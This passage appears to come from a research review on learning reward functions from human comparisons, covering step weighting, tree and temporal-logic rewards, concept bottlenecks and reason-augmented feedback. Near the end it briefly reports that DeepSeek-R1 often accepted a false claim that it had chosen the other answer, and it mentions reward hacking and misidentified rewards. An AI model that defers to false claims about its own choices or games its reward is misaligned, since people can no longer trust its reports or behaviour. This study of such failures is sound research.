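With τ = 0.7, which worked best, steps at distances of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The method then fits the usual preference model to the weighted sum of the rewards, Σ wₜ r(sₜ, aₜ), with no additional loss.

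With one demonstration and 200 simulated comparisons per task, agents trained with Gao and colleagues' method succeeded 69% of the time on average over eight robot-arm tasks. The average was 42% for the same reward learner without weights and 56% for the best method that used only comparisons. Some of this advantage comes from having a demonstration, so the fairer baselines are methods that also had one. Gao and colleagues' method beat those on most tasks. They also tried using their weights as targets for the rewards, as Hindsight PRIOR does. Success on the sweeping task dropped from 75% to 37%, perhaps because the two objectives conflicted.

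They repeated two of the tasks with 200 real human comparisons each. Their method succeeded in 56% of attempts at closing a box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for Kim and colleagues' transformer. This is the best evidence that any of these weighting schemes suits human judgements, although it covers only two tasks.

Gao and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones. On one task, the distance between the two distributions was 0.48 with the weights and 4.46 without. This shows that the method gives about the right number of high and low rewards, but a reward function that gave the high ones to the wrong steps could get the same result. Their plots of individual segments from two other tasks are more relevant, and in those the learned rewards rise and fall at roughly the right times.

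The method assumes that the steps most like the expert's are the ones that decided the choice. This is reasonable when one robot gets the lid onto the box and the other does not, but not when the decisive step is a mistake, because an expert doesn't make it. Suppose two ten-step segments match the demonstration exactly, except that in one the robot knocks over the vase, at a distance of 3.5 from the nearest expert step. With τ = 0.7, that step gets a weight of about 0.0007, compared with 0.1 if all steps counted equally. The penalty for breaking vases would have to be over 130 times as large to affect the prediction as much as it would with equal weights. A demonstration that includes a near miss with the vase would not help much, since the breakage itself would still be far from every expert step.

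It would be safer to give extra weight to steps unusually close to the demonstration or unusually far from it. But a robot can depart from a demonstration in many harmless ways, so this approach would need more comparisons to distinguish those from harmful departures.

### Longer trajectories

Picking out one decisive step from ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so it needs at least four comparisons at one bit each. Picking one from 500 takes about 9 bits, so in principle the number of comparisons need not grow very fast with the number of steps. If a simulator could make two trajectories that differ only in their first half, then only in a quarter, and so on, nine reliable answers would be enough to find a single decisive step among 500. Ordinary recordings differ in hundreds of ways at once, and the experiments show that finding decisive steps in them is much harder.

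Taranovic and colleagues varied the length of the segments from 1 to 64 steps on ten robot-arm tasks. When they trained agents on the learned scores for single steps, performance fell sharply as segments lengthened to about 16 steps, and stayed low for longer ones. They had fewer comparisons for the longer segments, which may explain some of the fall. However, agents trained on scores for whole segments learned from the same comparisons, and their performance fell much less.

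That second approach, their own method PAWS, scores each segment as a whole and trains the agent to imitate every step of the high-scoring ones. With 500 comparisons, its agents succeeded 78% of the time, against 63% to 67% for agents that used single-step scores. The PAWS agents also matched an expert's ranking of behaviour more closely, although the correlation was only 0.22, compared with 0.05. PAWS works well if each segment is good or bad throughout, as when operators differ in skill. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suitable when a segment mixes good and bad actions. It also doesn't identify which moment mattered, so it can produce a better agent without giving Alice anything more to read.

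The other methods have been tested less at different lengths. Hindsight PRIOR performed about as well with segments of 200 steps as with 50. Early and colleagues had more difficulty when they went from 100 steps to 500 in a task where a spacecraft has to land, wait and take off again. Many training runs got stuck, and the reported errors cover only the best five of ten models. They chose those five by comparing the learned rewards with the true ones, which is impossible when the scores come from people, though most of the failed runs also predicted the total scores badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* relies on judgements of whole trajectories and suggests that the difficulty of assigning credit may have made its results noisy.

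In these studies, raters were never asked which moments had decided their judgements. They could mark or explain the decisive part, or a judge could score each step against a rubric. With a simulator, researchers could also test a highlighted moment directly by replacing it with an ordinary step, keeping the rest of the trajectory as similar as possible, and asking the person to judge again. For example, suppose the highlighted moment is the robot slowing down as it passes Alice in the hall. If she still gives the robot a 1 when it rushes past her, slowing down did not earn the point.

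## Reward functions written as trees, rules and named concepts

Most systems that divide credit among steps store the result in a neural network, so Alice still couldn't read it. The alternative is to choose a readable form before learning starts and search only among reward functions in that form. Bewley and Lecue chose a decision tree, which assigns each step a reward based on the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot is close to its goal.

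### Growing a tree from comparisons

Their algorithm first gives each whole trajectory one score, chosen so that the gaps between scores match people's comparisons as closely as possible. It then divides each score equally among the trajectory's steps. The end points of the tree, its *leaves*, sort these steps into groups, and the reward for a leaf is the average over the steps that land in it:

r(leaf) = Σ nᵢ × (scoreᵢ / T) / Σ nᵢ

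Here nᵢ is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in the leaf, and T is the length of a trajectory.

The tree begins as a single leaf. At each stage, the algorithm tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the split that most reduces the squared differences between steps in the same leaf. Once the tree reaches a maximum size, the algorithm undoes the splits one at a time. It keeps the tree size with the lowest total of error on the comparisons and a small penalty for each leaf.

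Suppose one ten-step trajectory stays on bare floor and scores 8, and another spends four of its ten steps on carpet and scores 2. Dividing each score equally among the steps gives 0.8 per step in the first trajectory and 0.2 in the second. A split on carpet then gives carpet a reward of 0.2 and bare floor (10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2) / 16 = 0.575. Now suppose the second trajectory also has six steps near a lamp, and the first has none. Splitting on the lamp reduces the squared error by 0.77, compared with 0.45 for carpet, so the tree would split on the lamp first.

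Dividing scores equally is crude, but Bewley and Lecue found it more robust than the alternatives they tried. Fitting the leaf rewards by least squares, for example, gave extreme values to leaves that only unusually good or bad trajectories had visited.

The trees were tested on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a car to a goal, and crossing a maze containing lava to reach food. Each test used 600 to 620 comparisons, or about an hour of human time. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, the resulting agents matched an agent trained on that reward at balancing and driving, and did slightly worse at landing and the maze. When 62 people made the comparisons, the agents still did well at landing and balancing, but not at driving or the maze.

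The tree for the driving task shows why. Its top two questions sensibly give the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Further down, though, the tree penalises leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting position and even rewards facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, which made goals on the right easier to reach, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. As with the lamp, the algorithm had assigned reward to something that merely accompanied success. Some agents trained on this tree reached the goal, but others just drove forwards.

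Collecting comparisons while the agent learns can correct such errors if it continues long enough. In one landing run, one person gave all the comparisons early in training. The final tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the spacecraft crashed. When the person spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the landings became softer.

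*Reward Learning with Trees* extends the method to three aircraft-handling tasks and describes the trees as "broadly competitive" with neural networks. It replaces the splitting rule with one that directly reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. This change consistently improved most measures of performance. It also grows the tree from scratch after every update, because the original method tended to get stuck with poor early splits.

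The aircraft trees have about 20 leaves. If such a tree is balanced, a person needs only four or five questions to find the reward for a step. Predicting what an agent will do is harder, because its behaviour depends on rewards summed over a whole trajectory. In the driving task, reaching the goal gave the highest reward per step, but the agent that Bewley and Lecue examined spent most of its time in two leaves with moderate rewards. They could not have learned this from the tree alone, and relied on charts of the time the agent spent in each leaf during training.

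### Trees that start from pixels

These trees can only ask about features that someone has supplied, such as the distance to the goal. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, let each question use the raw input instead. At each branching point, the tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs x and turns it into a probability of going left:

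P(left) = σ(β(w · x + b))

This formula changes smoothly with the weights, so the whole tree can learn from comparisons by gradient descent, as a neural network does. However, each step now reaches every leaf with some probability, and its reward is an average over all of them. Using only the most probable leaf makes the reward easier to trace, but the average gives the agent more guidance while it learns. Kalra and Brown describe this as a tension between performance and interpretability.

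They tried the method on CartPole, a task where a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. Their training data came from random movements, and the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. The learned four-leaf tree rewarded keeping the pole upright but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. Plots of the tree's three questions revealed this gap, but watching an agent trained on the tree would not have, because the agent still did well from the usual starting positions.

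Plots like these work because CartPole has only four input numbers. For images, each question contains a small learned filter, which has no name and no threshold that a person could check. Kalra and Brown explain such a question in Atari games by ordering frames from most to least likely to go down the tree's left branch. The viewer has to guess what the frames at each end have in common. That may be difficult, since people did only moderately better than chance when Chen and colleagues asked them to identify an objective from sample answers.

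### Rules about the whole trajectory

A tree scores one step at a time. It cannot reward fetching a key before opening a door, an example of a non-Markovian reward, unless someone adds "has the key" to the features. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) describes the trajectory as a whole. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators combine them over time. Each rule also has a *robustness* score, which says by how much a trajectory keeps or breaks it:

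| Rule | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x is at least c | x − c |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| A or B | the higher of the two scores |
| always A | the lowest score of A at any moment |
| eventually A | the highest score of A at any moment |
| A until B | the best value, over all moments, of the lower of B's score then and A's lowest score up to then |

A trajectory scores positive if it keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. Suppose the rule is "always stay more than 2 metres away from Alice". A robot at distances of 5, 3, 1 and 6 metres has margins of 3, 1, −1 and 4, so it scores −1, its lowest margin. A robot at 5, 4, 3 and 6 metres has margins of 3, 2, 1 and 4, so it scores +1. Both end 6 metres away, so their final distance does not show which one came too close. The key-and-door preference becomes "eventually reach the key and, from then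 on, eventually reach the door".

Plain robustness depends on a single moment. A robot at 3.5, 5, 6 and 6 metres over four moments scores +1.5 and ranks above one at 5, 4, 3 and 6. But Alice might prefer the second robot because it gives her more room at the start. Weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) multiplies each score by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum. With weights of 0.25, 1, 1 and 1 on the four moments, the second robot scores 0.75 and the first 0.375, which would match that preference.

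Multiplying by a positive weight never changes a number's sign, so the robot that came within 1 metre has a negative score whatever the weights are, and always ranks below every robot that kept its distance. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to personalise driving while leaving the traffic rules fixed. The method looks for weights that reproduce as many of a person's comparisons as possible. If someone prefers rolling through a stop sign to stopping, no weights can reproduce that choice, and the method fits their other comparisons.

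Eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated drives at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. All the drives followed the rules. Trying 1,000 random settings, the simplest way to find weights, worked as well as gradient descent at the stop sign and was much faster. The table compares random search with two ordinary methods, a Boltzmann-style preference model and a support vector machine (a classifier), both using frequency measurements and the plain robustness score. The first two columns show how often each method predicted choices it wasn't trained on. The last two show how often it ranked a legal drive above an illegal one at the stop sign, for one participant.

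| | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing | Prefers legal drive, trained on legal drives only | Prefers legal drive, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rules | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference model | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The mathematics guarantees the 100% for weighted rules, so the informative figures are those for the other two methods. Both did worse than a coin toss after learning from legal drives alone. Adding illegal drives to the training data largely solved the problem here, but someone has to simulate each kind of violation in advance. The guarantee covers only compliance with the rules as written, so a car that perfectly follows a badly written rule can still be dangerous.

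### Fitting the weights better

Random search may miss the best weights. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, make an exact search practical by taking logarithms, which turn products into sums:

log(weight × margin) = log(weight) + log(margin)

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the method first removes every part of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the overall score. Those parts cannot affect the result. The remaining problem is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good general-purpose solvers exist. In a robot navigation test with five comparisons, reversing one changed the robot's route.

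They also used the method to rank Formula 1 drivers at Monza. An expert-style rule combined starting position, lap times, pit stops, laps completed and the gap to the car ahead. The researchers fitted its weights to three earlier races and used it to predict the 2025 finishing order. With cars that failed to finish excluded, the solver put 92.9% of driver pairs in the right order in the earlier races, while random search averaged 86.7%. On the 2025 race, the solver got 81.7% right and random search averaged 82.5%.

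With the non-finishers included, the solver did better on the new race, at 85.3% against 78.8%. But when the researchers removed lap times from the rule, its accuracy fell from 90.2% on the earlier races to 64.7% on the new one. Choosing what goes into the rule seems to matter more here than finding the best weights, and that choice requires someone who knows both the subject and temporal logic.

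The effect of a weight depends on the operator, although Karagulle and colleagues describe each weight as a measure of importance. "Always" takes the minimum, so among trajectories that keep the rule, a moment with a *small* weight is more likely to decide the score. "Eventually" takes the maximum, so a moment with a large weight is more likely to decide it. A person who sees 0.25 next to the first moment of Alice's rule could easily misread it as meaning that she cares least about the start.

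### Rankings that no weights can produce

Some preferences are out of reach however well the weights fit. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, give an example with the rule "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four options:

| Option | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

The weighted score is the lower of w₁x and w₂y. Varying the weights can produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings of the four options, and in all seven either option 1 or option 4 comes last. If x were the robot's clearance around Alice and y its clearance around a vase, the rule could not represent someone whose least favourite option is a compromise between the two.

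Writing the same rule twice with "or" between the copies makes all 24 rankings possible, because each copy has its own weights. Using "and" instead doesn't help. The "or" version permits the same behaviour as the original rule, so a reader would see a pointless repetition, and the preference would be entirely in the weights.

Karagulle and colleagues also tested whether a realistic navigation rule could rank 12 similar robot trajectories in every possible order. The rule failed the test, but it might still be able to produce every order, because the test checks a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. They found that the rule can produce every ranking of some set of 45 trajectories, though a real robot might be unable to follow those trajectories.

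### Learning the goals as well

With weighted rules, a person has to write the rule. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) learns the goals themselves. Its *preference automaton* is a diagram of ranked states connected by arrows, and each event moves the automaton along an arrow.

In their example, a bee robot pollinates a garden. Its supervisor most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other type of flower. The worst outcomes are pollinating nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two types without starting on tulips both fall in between, and the supervisor does not rank these two against each other. A numerical reward would have to rank one above the other or make them equal, but the automaton can leave them incomparable. The garden looks the same whether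 the tulips or the daisies were pollinated first, but the automaton ends in a different state for each order.

The algorithm starts with a separate state for every beginning of a sequence in the data, then merges states unless merging them would contradict a comparison. Finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for every case. However, Rahmani and Fu prove that their algorithm recovers the correct automaton efficiently if the comparisons cover certain key sequences.

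Random data can do this only if there is a lot of it. With 50 sequences, the algorithm found the bee supervisor's automaton in one of ten trials. With 200 sequences, each compared with half of the others, it succeeded in nine of ten, but this required at least 10,000 comparisons. The answers came from a program that never made a mistake, whereas real people contradict themselves. A single wrong answer can block a correct merger, so the method would need to tolerate some errors before it could learn from Alice.

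### Scores built from named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* is a model that has to predict a set of named attributes before it can give a final score. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, apply the idea to chatbot answers. One network rates an answer on ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity and safety. Another reads the user's request and decides how much each concept should count. The reward is the weighted sum:

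reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

If the model scores an answer badly, a person can look up which concept lowered the score. It is less clear why each concept got its weight, because the weights come from a neural network and change with every request.

Training the model requires labels for the concepts as well as overall preferences, such as which of two answers is more truthful. Labelling ten concepts for every pair would be expensive, so Laguna and colleagues select the questions with the highest *expected information gain*. They consider many plausible versions of the model and calculate

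gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that the first answer is more truthful and another gives 10%. The average prediction is 50%, with an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each version on its own has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The expected gain from asking the question is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If both versions gave 50%, the gain would be zero, because their predictions are the same. This may explain why choosing the questions with the most uncertain concepts was little better than choosing at random.

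Expected information gain improved concept accuracy fastest, while overall preference accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit was a more faithful explanation. All of this evidence comes from written answers, and the language model GPT-4o supplied the concept labels. For a robot, concepts like "kept off the carpet" or "slowed down near people" would be easy to name, but the labeller would have to see the whole trajectory.

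### Simplifying a reward after learning

If the reward function is already a neural network, it may still be possible to display it in a simpler form. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use the fact that many different reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. Leaving out discounting, one can choose any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

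new reward = old reward + Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

These additions cancel along a trajectory except at its two ends, so the ranking of ways to behave stays the same. Jenner and Gleave search for the Φ that makes most rewards close to zero, or makes them vary as little as possible from step to step.

This could fix the misleading reward from the door example, which was 0 for a step towards the door, −1 for waiting and −2 for a step away. If Φ is the number of steps left to the door, the new reward is −1 in all three cases. Alice would then read that she wants the robot to arrive soon, which is correct.

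In small grids, the method recovered simple rewards that the researchers had deliberately obscured in this way. But rewards learned from simulated comparisons still looked noisy in the grids after simplification, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, in which case a cleaner picture would have been misleading. The original reward may also be easier or harder for an agent to learn from than the simplified one, so the agent's actual behaviour can differ from what the display suggests.

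### Who has read these reward functions

Bewley and Lecue's 62 participants compared videos, said how likely they thought the method was to succeed and ranked the tasks by difficulty, but did not have to interpret a tree. The eight people in the driving study gave preferences without having to explain the resulting weights. Laguna and colleagues measured interpretability by how well the concepts matched GPT-4o's labels, and Jenner and Gleave judged their pictures by eye. None of these four studies tested whether an outsider could use the result to predict an agent's behaviour or find a mistake.

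Such tests are possible, as *Reward Learning with Trees* shows by citing 2022 work by Sanneman and Shah that compares ways of explaining rewards on human-oriented measures. For now, the best evidence that readable rewards help is that researchers found real faults by reading them, such as the corridor in the driving task and the missing track limits in CartPole. These researchers had designed the methods and knew the true reward and how the recordings had been made, so their job was much easier than Alice's would be.

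## Asking for reasons and inferring preferences in words

Suppose Alice watches pairs of robots carry plates across a table that has a cup on it. In every pair, one robot knocks the cup over and the other goes around it but moves more slowly, and Alice always prefers the slower robot. If the reward function has one weight for avoiding the cup and another for moving slowly, the probability of her choices depends only on their sum. If the sum is 3, the comparison formula gives each choice a probability of 95%, however the 3 points are divided between the two weights.

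The division matters when a fast robot avoids the cup and a slow one knocks it over. The formula predicts a 95% chance that Alice prefers the fast robot if all 3 points are on the cup, but 5% if all 3 are on slowness. Another thousand pairs of the original kind would not help determine the right division, but a reason would. If Alice says she chose the robot because "it avoided the cup", the points belong on the cup.

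Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that reward functions learned from comparisons can fail badly even with plenty of data. They trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons made by a program. The reward functions predicted 93% to 98% of new comparisons correctly, but agents trained on them succeeded only 10%, 60% and 1% of the time. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded at least 83% of the time. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient. The spoon nearly always approached from the front in the recordings, so the reward function favoured moving it further back, and the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, removing irrelevant features from the input helped a great deal, but this requires knowing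 which features are irrelevant.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, get this information from what people leave out. If someone explains a choice by naming certain features, the method assumes that the others did not matter. It swaps the values of those other features between the two options, keeps the person's answer, and adds the result to the training data. From Alice's plates, it would create the comparison her data lacked, in which a fast robot that avoids the cup is labelled better than a slow one that knocks it over. In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning. But it requires a list of named features, and a person who gives only their main reason may still care about the rest.

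### Turning a reason into a direction

Camera images and joint positions don't come with a list like that. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, therefore use the wording of the reason itself. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents trajectories and sentences as vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. A neural network, the *trajectory encoder*, turns each step into a vector and combines these into one vector φ for the whole trajectory. An existing language model, T5, turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The language model is frozen, meaning that training does not change it, so only the trajectory encoder learns. The reward is

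reward = φ · θ

ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Suppose ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8). Early in training, the preferred trajectory has φ = (1, 4) and the other has φ = (1, 0). Their rewards are 3.8 and 0.6, so the model predicts the choice with 96% confidence. But the component along the stated reason, ψ, contributes 0.6 to both rewards, so the whole difference in reward comes from something the person did not mention.

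Two terms in the training objective correct this. One applies the comparison formula to the reward from φ∥ alone, which here predicts only 50%. The other penalises the squared difference in the reward from φ⊥, which is 3.2² = 10.24. If training moves the vectors to (5, 2) and (0, 2), the reason accounts for a difference of 3 points and the remainder for none. A third term prevents the φ∥ reward from dominating the total. A looser version of the method requires only that the reason account for more of the difference than everything else does. Reasons are needed only during training, since the finished model scores a trajectory with φ · θ.

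For the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up, push, pull or place the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two of these tasks and always blue in the other two. A program supplied 1,000 comparisons per task, or 500 when the input was images, each with the reason "the cube is larger". The researchers then swapped the colours. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons each reward model got right after the swap.

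| | States, two tasks | States, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, one model per task | 68.5 | 80.6 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| No reasons, one shared model | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Reasons as an extra score to predict | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

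The third row adapts Peng and colleagues' method to data without named features. A score below 50% means the model usually chose the wrong cube. ReCouPLe helped most with images, where colour is hard to ignore. With states and four tasks, though, the strict version was hardly better than a shared model trained without reasons. Training on red and blue cubes together had probably already weakened the link with colour.

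That variety may also be essential to ReCouPLe. The encoder learns from scratch, so the word "larger" has no built-in connection to the input that measures size. If every large cube were red, an encoder that represented redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" would fit the data perfectly. Large blue cubes with the same reason rule this out. In every colour test, ReCouPLe trained on at least two tasks with opposite colours. If it trained only on Alice's plates, it could represent slowness along the direction for "it avoided the cup".

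In another test, the background colour indicated the preferred trajectory in two pushing tasks, and the reasons varied. After the colours were swapped, the shared model without reasons was right 37% and 23% of the time, and the looser ReCouPLe 79% and 90%. On a task it had not trained on, the strict version scored 66%, compared with 55% for the shared model. These results are encouraging, but none of the reasons came from people. In the tests with varied reasons, the program drew each one from the parts of the true reward that favoured the chosen trajectory, so the reasons were nearly always relevant, which people's reasons may not be.

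### Predicting the reason as well as the choice

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used real human labels, though only 350 of them. People compared two paths taken by a simulated off-road robot, chose one, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A small neural network processes the features of each step and has two outputs. The *reward head* scores the step, and the *reason head* uses the average over the clip to predict which reasons the person ticked. Training minimises

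loss = preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation

The regularisation term penalises large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. The robot then trained on its ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned human reward. Three annotators compared the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.2 |
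|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices helped a lot, but regularisation helped at least as much and required no extra labels. When reasons were added to regularisation, the annotators did not like the paths any better, although the robot kept slightly further from obstacles. Reasons may have helped partly by stabilising a network trained on very little data.

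The design also doesn't make the reward depend on the reasons. The two heads share their early layers, but the reward head can still use speed while the reason head correctly predicts "safe clearance". And if every preferred robot is slow, the reason head can learn to predict "safe clearance" from slowness. The predicted reasons therefore may not explain the reward.

### Writing the preference as sentences

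A person may give no reasons at all, and a system then has to work them out from behaviour. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, have a language model write the preferences as short sentences and test them by acting on them:

1. An agent does the same task as the user, following the current list of preferences. The list starts out empty.
2. If the agent's trajectory differs from the user's, the language model revises the list to explain the difference.
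3. The language model splits compound preferences into parts, such as "use emojis" and "write using conditional expressions".
4. The agent tries again with the new list. This repeats until the trajectories match, up to three times.
5. The language model checks each part against the user's other examples, scoring it from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). It drops any part that averages below 0.25.

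In one of the two test environments, users walk around a 5 × 5 grid and collect objects whose colour or shape they like. One user collects a yellow triangle, a blue circle and a green pentagon, and leaves a red pentagon and a red square. The user's true preferences are "likes yellow", "likes circles", "dislikes red" and "dislikes squares", and they collected the green pentagon only because it was on the way. The language model is given the collected objects but not the route, so it might well propose "likes green". If that preference scores +1, −1 and 0 on the user's other examples, the average is 0 and PREDICT removes it.

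In the other environment, PLUME, the agent summarises articles and writes emails in a user's preferred style. GPT-4o played the users there, while simple rules generated the preferences in the grid. Each user provided five examples. In the table, a score of 0 is the performance of an agent given no preferences, and 100 is the performance of an agent given the true ones.

| | Grid | Summaries | Emails |
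|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 3 | – | – |
| CIPHER, an earlier method that infers preferences in words | – | 29 | 35 |
| PREDICT with one revision, no splitting and no checking | 61 | 59 | 68 |
| Full PREDICT | 69 | 72 | 75 |
| Showing the language model the user's past examples | – | 81 | 75 |
| Full PREDICT and past examples | – | 89 | 93 |

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report gains of 66.2 points over imitation learning and 41.0 over CIPHER. The stripped-down version of their method, which works much like CIPHER but with different prompts, achieved most of these gains. The full loop added between 7 and 13 points and used about six times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In the grid, the overlap between the inferred and true lists was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Two lists of four preferences would overlap about this much if they shared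 two or three.

For writing tasks, showing the language model past examples worked as well as giving it the list of inferred preferences, or better, but it leaves the user no written preferences to correct. The list is also about a tenth as long, so the agent has less to process each time. The harder problem for robots is that PREDICT needs every trajectory described in words, which the paper acknowledges may be impossible where subtle movements matter.

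### After PREDICT

The direct successor, *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), dropped the grid and kept only the writing tasks. The revised method, PROSE, allows up to five revisions. Averaged over four language models, PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 points, and the check against other examples contributed less than 2 points. In a small study, 16 people preferred text generated using PROSE and past examples over text generated using past examples alone 69% of the time.

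*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) helps robots apply a person's preference to new objects by putting the preference into words. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with the shortest path and writes down the intention behind the difference. If someone keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics" is more useful than "avoid laptops", because it also covers a glass of water near a phone. When the robot meets an unfamiliar object, the language model uses the sentence to match that object to one from training, and the robot applies the reward it has already learned. In simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names. Unlike PREDICT, GIFT does not test the sentence by generating behaviour from it, so a mistake in the sentence would carry over to every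 new object.

Other systems ask the person to put part of their preference into words. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses both a demonstration and a spoken or written instruction to infer whether the user cares about the robot's distance from the table, the laptop or the person. *QuickLAP* (2025) treats a physical correction and a comment on it as evidence about the same reward weights and uses both to update them.

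The toughest test so far is Shin, Lù and colleagues' *AdaptArena* (2026), which gives a software agent 480 web tasks whose instructions omit a preference, such as travelling by bike. The preference appears only in recordings of the user's earlier browsing, which another agent simulated by following known preferences. The system retrieves two relevant recordings, and a small language model summarises the preference in a sentence. The best agent succeeded on 15.6% of tasks, compared with 7.7% without the recordings and 82.9% when given the true preference.

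The recordings contained the information, since two people who viewed 60 of them identified the preference 86% of the time on average. Their task was easier than the system's, because the system also had to find the right recording. Still, the system's sentence describing the preference was often plausible but wrong. When someone narrowed down a list of products, the system frequently inferred that they like to sort it, for example by price.

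### Checking whether a reason is true

People can also give plausible but wrong reasons for their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants did not report the switch 91% of the time, and many justified the wrong answer. One praised a rejected answer as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet. Wu also cites an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none mentioned its position.

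This shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what drove a choice, but not that reasons are usually false. Some of Wu's participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they had not reported the switch, and a robot knocking over a cup is easier to remember than a paragraph of unfamiliar text. Language models are not a safe substitute. When Wu told DeepSeek-R1 that it had chosen the other answer, the model accepted this 51.7% of the time if it had given only its choice, and 1.5% of the time if its earlier reasoning was still in view.

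A false reason could do more damage than no reason. If Alice prefers slow robots but says "it avoided the cup", ReCouPLe's strict version will train the reward to ignore slowness. PREDICT's check against other examples would not catch the error, because the slow robot avoided the cup in all of them. A stated reason is most useful for choosing which comparison to ask for next. Here, asking Alice to choose between a fast robot that avoids the cup and a slow one that knocks it over would test her reason.

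### What reasons cost

Peng and colleagues measured the effort in a study with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question. Those who described which features mattered did not take significantly longer than those who only made comparisons. Those who compared the options on every feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in time. The participants had also learned the scoring rule in advance, so they did not have to work out their own reasons.

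Asking for reasons only some of the time may be enough. When Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues kept the reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, the strict version of ReCouPLe got 78% of the colour-swapped picking comparisons right, against 82% with all the reasons and 54% for a single-task model with none. They suggest asking for a reason only when it is likely to be informative. Another option is to replace the comparisons with a short conversation. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) has a language model question the user within a fixed number of messages, then write up the answers as a numbered list of rules. The user can read this list straight away, but it can include only what they thought to mention.

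## Judging behaviour from images and video

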